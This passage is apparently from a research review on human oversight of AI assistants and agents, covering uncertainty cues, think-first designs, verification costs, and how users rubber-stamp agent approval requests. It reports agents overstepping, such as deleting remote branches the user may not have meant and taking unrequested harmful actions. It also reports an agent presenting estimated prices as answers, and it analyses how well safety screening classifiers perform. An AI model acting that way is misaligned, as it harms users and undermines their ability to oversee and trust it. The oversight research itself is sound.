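The first row gives the accuracy of people who answered the same questions without the AI. Expressing the AI's doubt in the first person helped people overcome its wrong answers, without making them less accurate when it was right or taking more time on average. But people without the AI were still much more accurate on the questions it got wrong, and they finished sooner.

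The AI's expressions of doubt made people more careful in general, because the experimenters had it express doubt about equally often for right and wrong answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, people in the group that saw first-person doubt were right 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in the group that never saw any doubt. But people who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25).

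An AI assistant's expressions of doubt should be more useful if they appear mainly with wrong answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 people and three language models. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, which users do not normally see, with people's estimates of whether each answer was right.

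When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, the models assigned the right one a higher probability about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only about 59 or 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong.

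Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then kept only the judgments where the wording matched the model's probability. In these cases, people were much better at judging which answers were likely to be right. But when they answered multiple-choice questions themselves, the matching made them no more accurate. They usually gave the model's answer, and when they changed it, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

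Ordinary chatbot answers rarely include such well-matched warnings. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models expressed doubt in 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones. Someone who checked only the answers that sounded unsure would therefore miss three-quarters of the errors.

Expressing doubt about correct answers may also cause people to reject them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), one system expressed doubt based on its own estimate of uncertainty, and 69 percent of the statements it marked as doubtful were wrong. People's acceptance of these wrong statements fell from 57 to 41 percent, but their acceptance of the correct ones fell further, from 87 to 49 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that false warnings do harm.

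Showing which parts of an answer are uncertain does not necessarily help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the markings instead of checking the answer themselves, as Loft and colleagues' participants did with explanations.

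### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs make people think about a question before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs by showing people pictures of meals and asking them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. The AI found the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In one design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it.

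When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation found the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time and followed the AI's mistake 64 percent of the time. With the think-first designs, those figures were 27 percent and 48 percent. People with no AI found the right ingredient on 49 percent of the same questions.

Overall accuracy hardly changed (57 percent with the think-first designs and 56 percent without them), so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. We estimate from the published averages that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72 to 67 percent. The designs therefore led people to accept bad advice less often but reject good advice more often.

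People found the think-first designs more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them. The more people liked and trusted a system, though, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks, and their opinions were also a poor guide to which prompt worked best. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding mental effort, but people thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful.

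The benefit does not extend to every kind of decision. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence.

Answering first also takes time. Someone who works out every answer before seeing the AI's has already done the task, so the AI can improve the answer but can't save much work. The extra effort may be worthwhile for a medical diagnosis, but few people would accept it for routine questions.

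### The cost of checking an answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people might as well do the task. On this view, it matters little for a single decision whether the explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. An explanation invented afterwards can still be useful if it contains facts the person can check.

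Their main example is a maze. Finding a way out can take a long search, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive is much less useful, because a negative review can also contain genuine praise.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to test whether explaining an AI's answers makes people less likely to follow its mistakes. Drawing the AI's route reduced this overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), but not in small or medium ones, which people could solve without much trouble. People followed the AI's mistakes more often when the route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it appeared as a line, and less often when a correct answer paid more.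 The mazes were a favourable test for explanations, because whenever the AI was wrong, its route visibly passed through a wall.

Fok and Weld also reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed people to check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did equally well without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which may have influenced their judgments.

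Some explanations are much easier to check than others. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the AI assistant Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which put Brazil's share at just under half and contradict the answer. People were more accurate when wrong answers came with contradictory explanations than with consistent ones (30 percent compared with 17), but they still accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations were contradictory.

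Suppose that answering the question without help takes 60 seconds, and that the AI is right 90 percent of the time. Someone who checks its answer, and starts again if the check fails, spends on average:

time per question = time to check + share of answers that are wrong × time to do the task

This assumes that the check catches every error and never rejects a right answer. If the check takes 10 seconds, the average is 10 + 0.1 × 60, or 16 seconds, which saves 44 seconds. Checking saves time only if it takes less than the time to do the task multiplied by the share of answers that are right, which is 54 seconds here.

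Dividing the two numbers exposes an error only if the explanation contradicts the answer. If the explanation had put South America's population at 300 million, Brazil's share would have been 71 percent and the wrong answer would have seemed correct. To catch that error, the user has to look up the figures, which is most of the original task. If that takes 50 seconds, the average time is 56 seconds and the AI saves almost no time. A link that opens at the right figures might cut the check to 15 seconds and the average to 21.

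In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using a full document, a few passages that software had retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and were about as accurate. They were also quick with the explanations, but relied too much on the AI and became less accurate. By contrast, people who examined reasoning traces for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the traces were long, repetitive and hard to follow, and some resorted to web searches.

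People may skip a check even when it takes less effort than the task itself, because accepting the answer unchecked takes even less. A check is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a wrong answer would give the user an hour of extra work. If one answer in 100 is wrong, each unchecked answer adds an average of 36 seconds of work, so a 15-second check is worthwhile but a 50-second check is not. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the average is under four seconds, and neither check is worthwhile.

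Checks therefore need to be quicker when assistants are more accurate, at least where mistakes do little harm. Where a mistake could do serious harm, even a slow check may be justified. The experiments provide little evidence about whether people would still check after hundreds of right answers, because the AI systems they used were wrong between 16 and 50 percent of the time.

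## Plans and approval requests from AI agents

When an AI assistant only answers questions, the user can check an answer before acting on it. AI agents act on the user's behalf by browsing websites, running commands, changing files and handling accounts, and some of these actions are hard to undo. Like the designers of autopilots and uninhabited vehicles, designers of AI agents must choose whether the system waits for consent or goes ahead unless the user steps in. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that developers can set an agent's autonomy deliberately, however capable the agent is.

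Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command, so users could not leave it alone with a long task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans now run without these requests, and a second AI program blocks actions that it classifies as dangerous.

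### What each design asks of the user

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets users edit an agent's plan before it starts, watch its browser and take over, approve irreversible actions, and read a summary at the end.

These designs show the user different things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a software project. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

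| Design | What the user might see | What the user has to judge | Chance of catching the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to edit | "Find old branches, then delete them" | Whether the steps suit the goal | Poor, unless the plan says which branches |
| Approval request | The deletion command | What the command will do | Good, if the user can read it and notices the word "remote" |
| Watching without requests | A stream of commands and results | Whether and when to interrupt | Depends on looking just before the deletion |
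| Summary afterwards | "Deleted the old branches" | Whether the finished work is right | Too late to prevent the deletion |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. Approval requests can make such details visible, but many include too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products displayed little more than "Allow this action?", while most showed the raw command on a single line. Even when a command is readable, its effects may not be clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. A request that states the effect, such as "Delete 14 branches that your colleagues also use", would be much easier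 to judge.

### Editing plans and approving steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's work by editing its plan, controlling its steps, or both. The 248 participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the plan. Some could approve each action, give feedback on it or replace it. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

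| Task | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (correct plan, frequent error in carrying it out) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Involving people made no significant difference overall, because it helped with some tasks and hurt with others. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one. People could fix this by editing the plan but not by approving steps. In the trip task, the plan was sound but the agent chose an unsuitable itinerary, so only people who controlled the steps could correct it. In the alarm task, people who edited the plan often made it worse.

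People also had great trouble recognising a flawed plan. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Based on the published averages, those who could not edit trusted the three correct plans and the three flawed ones equally often, 87 percent of the time, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about zero. This slightly understates their judgment, because one flawed plan still succeeded about three times in four. But the currency plan never succeeded as written, and 84 percent of these participants trusted it. Being able to edit did not significantly improve people's judgment, and involvement in both stages raised their workload.

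The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those of 2026. Better agents write fewer flawed plans, so users have fewer errors to fix but just as many chances to make a plan worse.

A newer experiment produced more favorable results for plans. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took problematic actions less often under the arrangements built around a plan, but those arrangements helped people much less with correcting such actions once they were visible. Planning together may prevent some problems without preparing the user to handle those that still occur.

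Watching an agent work can strain people's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to trick visitors, such as by hiding terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised an agent. But the screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and people who divided their attention between the two became less aware of the tricks and found the work more demanding.

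### Checking work that looks finished

Many users will leave an agent running and check its work when it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. The agent's record of its work was long and repetitive, and several participants found it hard to review.

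The second study compared three shorter displays. People caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the list took them longer. The tasks differed between displays, so the gap is only suggestive evidence that the list works better. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which may help explain the lower rate with the flowchart, since it shows little except the process.

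For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list to the full record and compared this new display with the original. People who found an error did so faster with the new display (230 seconds, compared with 271). The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from accepting two more right answers, as it did with the charts in the vehicle task. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The green check marks beside the requirements may have reassured them, since a requirement got one even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

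People can also do a lot of checking without testing what matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The programmers knew that those checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, although they did more than run the required checks in 65 cases. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not see what it meant. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect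 remained.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so it is uncertain how quickly the effect fades.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Outside the laboratory, Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent in March 2026 and 97 percent in August. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans they were shown, though they may often have done so because they preferred another approach rather than because they thought the plan was dangerous.

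Many users turn off approval requests altogether. According to a summary of *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

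These users seem to be moving from management by consent to management by exception, where they have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so more interruptions may not mean closer attention. The Decoder, a technology news site, was sceptical, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without looking closely, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. The rate among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61 percent) was not significantly different from the rate among the rest (67 percent). Developers who had heard of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Those who gave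 agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when a request did appear.

Reviews of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

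### When approval shows inattention

These approval rates don't by themselves show that people are careless, because a careful user would approve every request if all of them were sound.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten should be refused. A careful user refuses those ten and 20 harmless ones. A careless user refuses 30 at random and will probably catch none of the ten. Both users approve 97 percent of the requests. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which requests should have been refused. They could ask experts to judge a random sample without seeing what the user decided, or they could plant dangerous requests and count how many of them users refuse. Either way, to calculate sensitivity, they also need the share of harmless requests that users refuse.

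Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

This test of a first failure had far more participants than the aviation and process-control experiments could recruit, and the result is bad, though it probably overstates the problem somewhat. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. The decline over a session may also be partly a selection effect, since the people who reach 50 requests may be the ones who click fastest.

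Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless requests. If they refused 3 percent, as ordinary users do, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their response bias (c) about −1.5. This would mean they had some ability to recognise a dangerous command, but a very strong tendency to approve outweighed it.

Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic screening. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Many users had also given standing permission for broad types of command, so some of the harmful actions may never have triggered an approval request.

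### Fewer requests, in better places

One argument for having agents ask for approval less often is that users who get too many requests may let the agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. Something went wrong in all 290 cases, so they do not show how often either practice causes harm.

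Screening could make each request more worth reading. In Anthropic's tests, the screening program flagged 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and caught 83 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and asks the user to approve only those that such a program flags. The user gets about 48 requests instead of 10,000, and about eight of the 48 are dangerous. A user who catches half of those eight stops four, while one who clicks through all 10,000 requests and catches 5 percent of the dangerous ones will probably stop one at most.

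*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents ask for approval when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope of the task. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Limiting the damage an agent can do also reduces the need to ask. One of the 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) tried agents out in a sandbox, an environment where mistakes can't affect anything outside it.

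The objection to automatic screening is that a program has to decide which actions the user never sees. In the example, two of the ten dangerous actions go ahead without a request. A user who examined all 10,000 actions and caught nine of the ten dangerous ones would be safer with the old design, and Anthropic concedes that automatic screening is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. The company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to systems in use. Such careful users may be rare, however. In the experiment with planted commands, testers refused only six of the 116 that the screening program let through.

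An agent that decides whether to request approval one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. An agent might read a confidential report and, an hour later, post a summary to a public page, with the user allowing each action. A request for approval before posting would help only if it mentioned that the agent had read the report.

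An agent that stops asking about actions its user always approves risks mistaking careless approvals for considered decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Fewer requests might also change how users interpret the absence of one. Users who learn that their agent asks about dangerous actions may assume that nothing dangerous is happening when it doesn't ask, much as people in Bowden and colleagues' experiment seem to have trusted the absence of highlighting.
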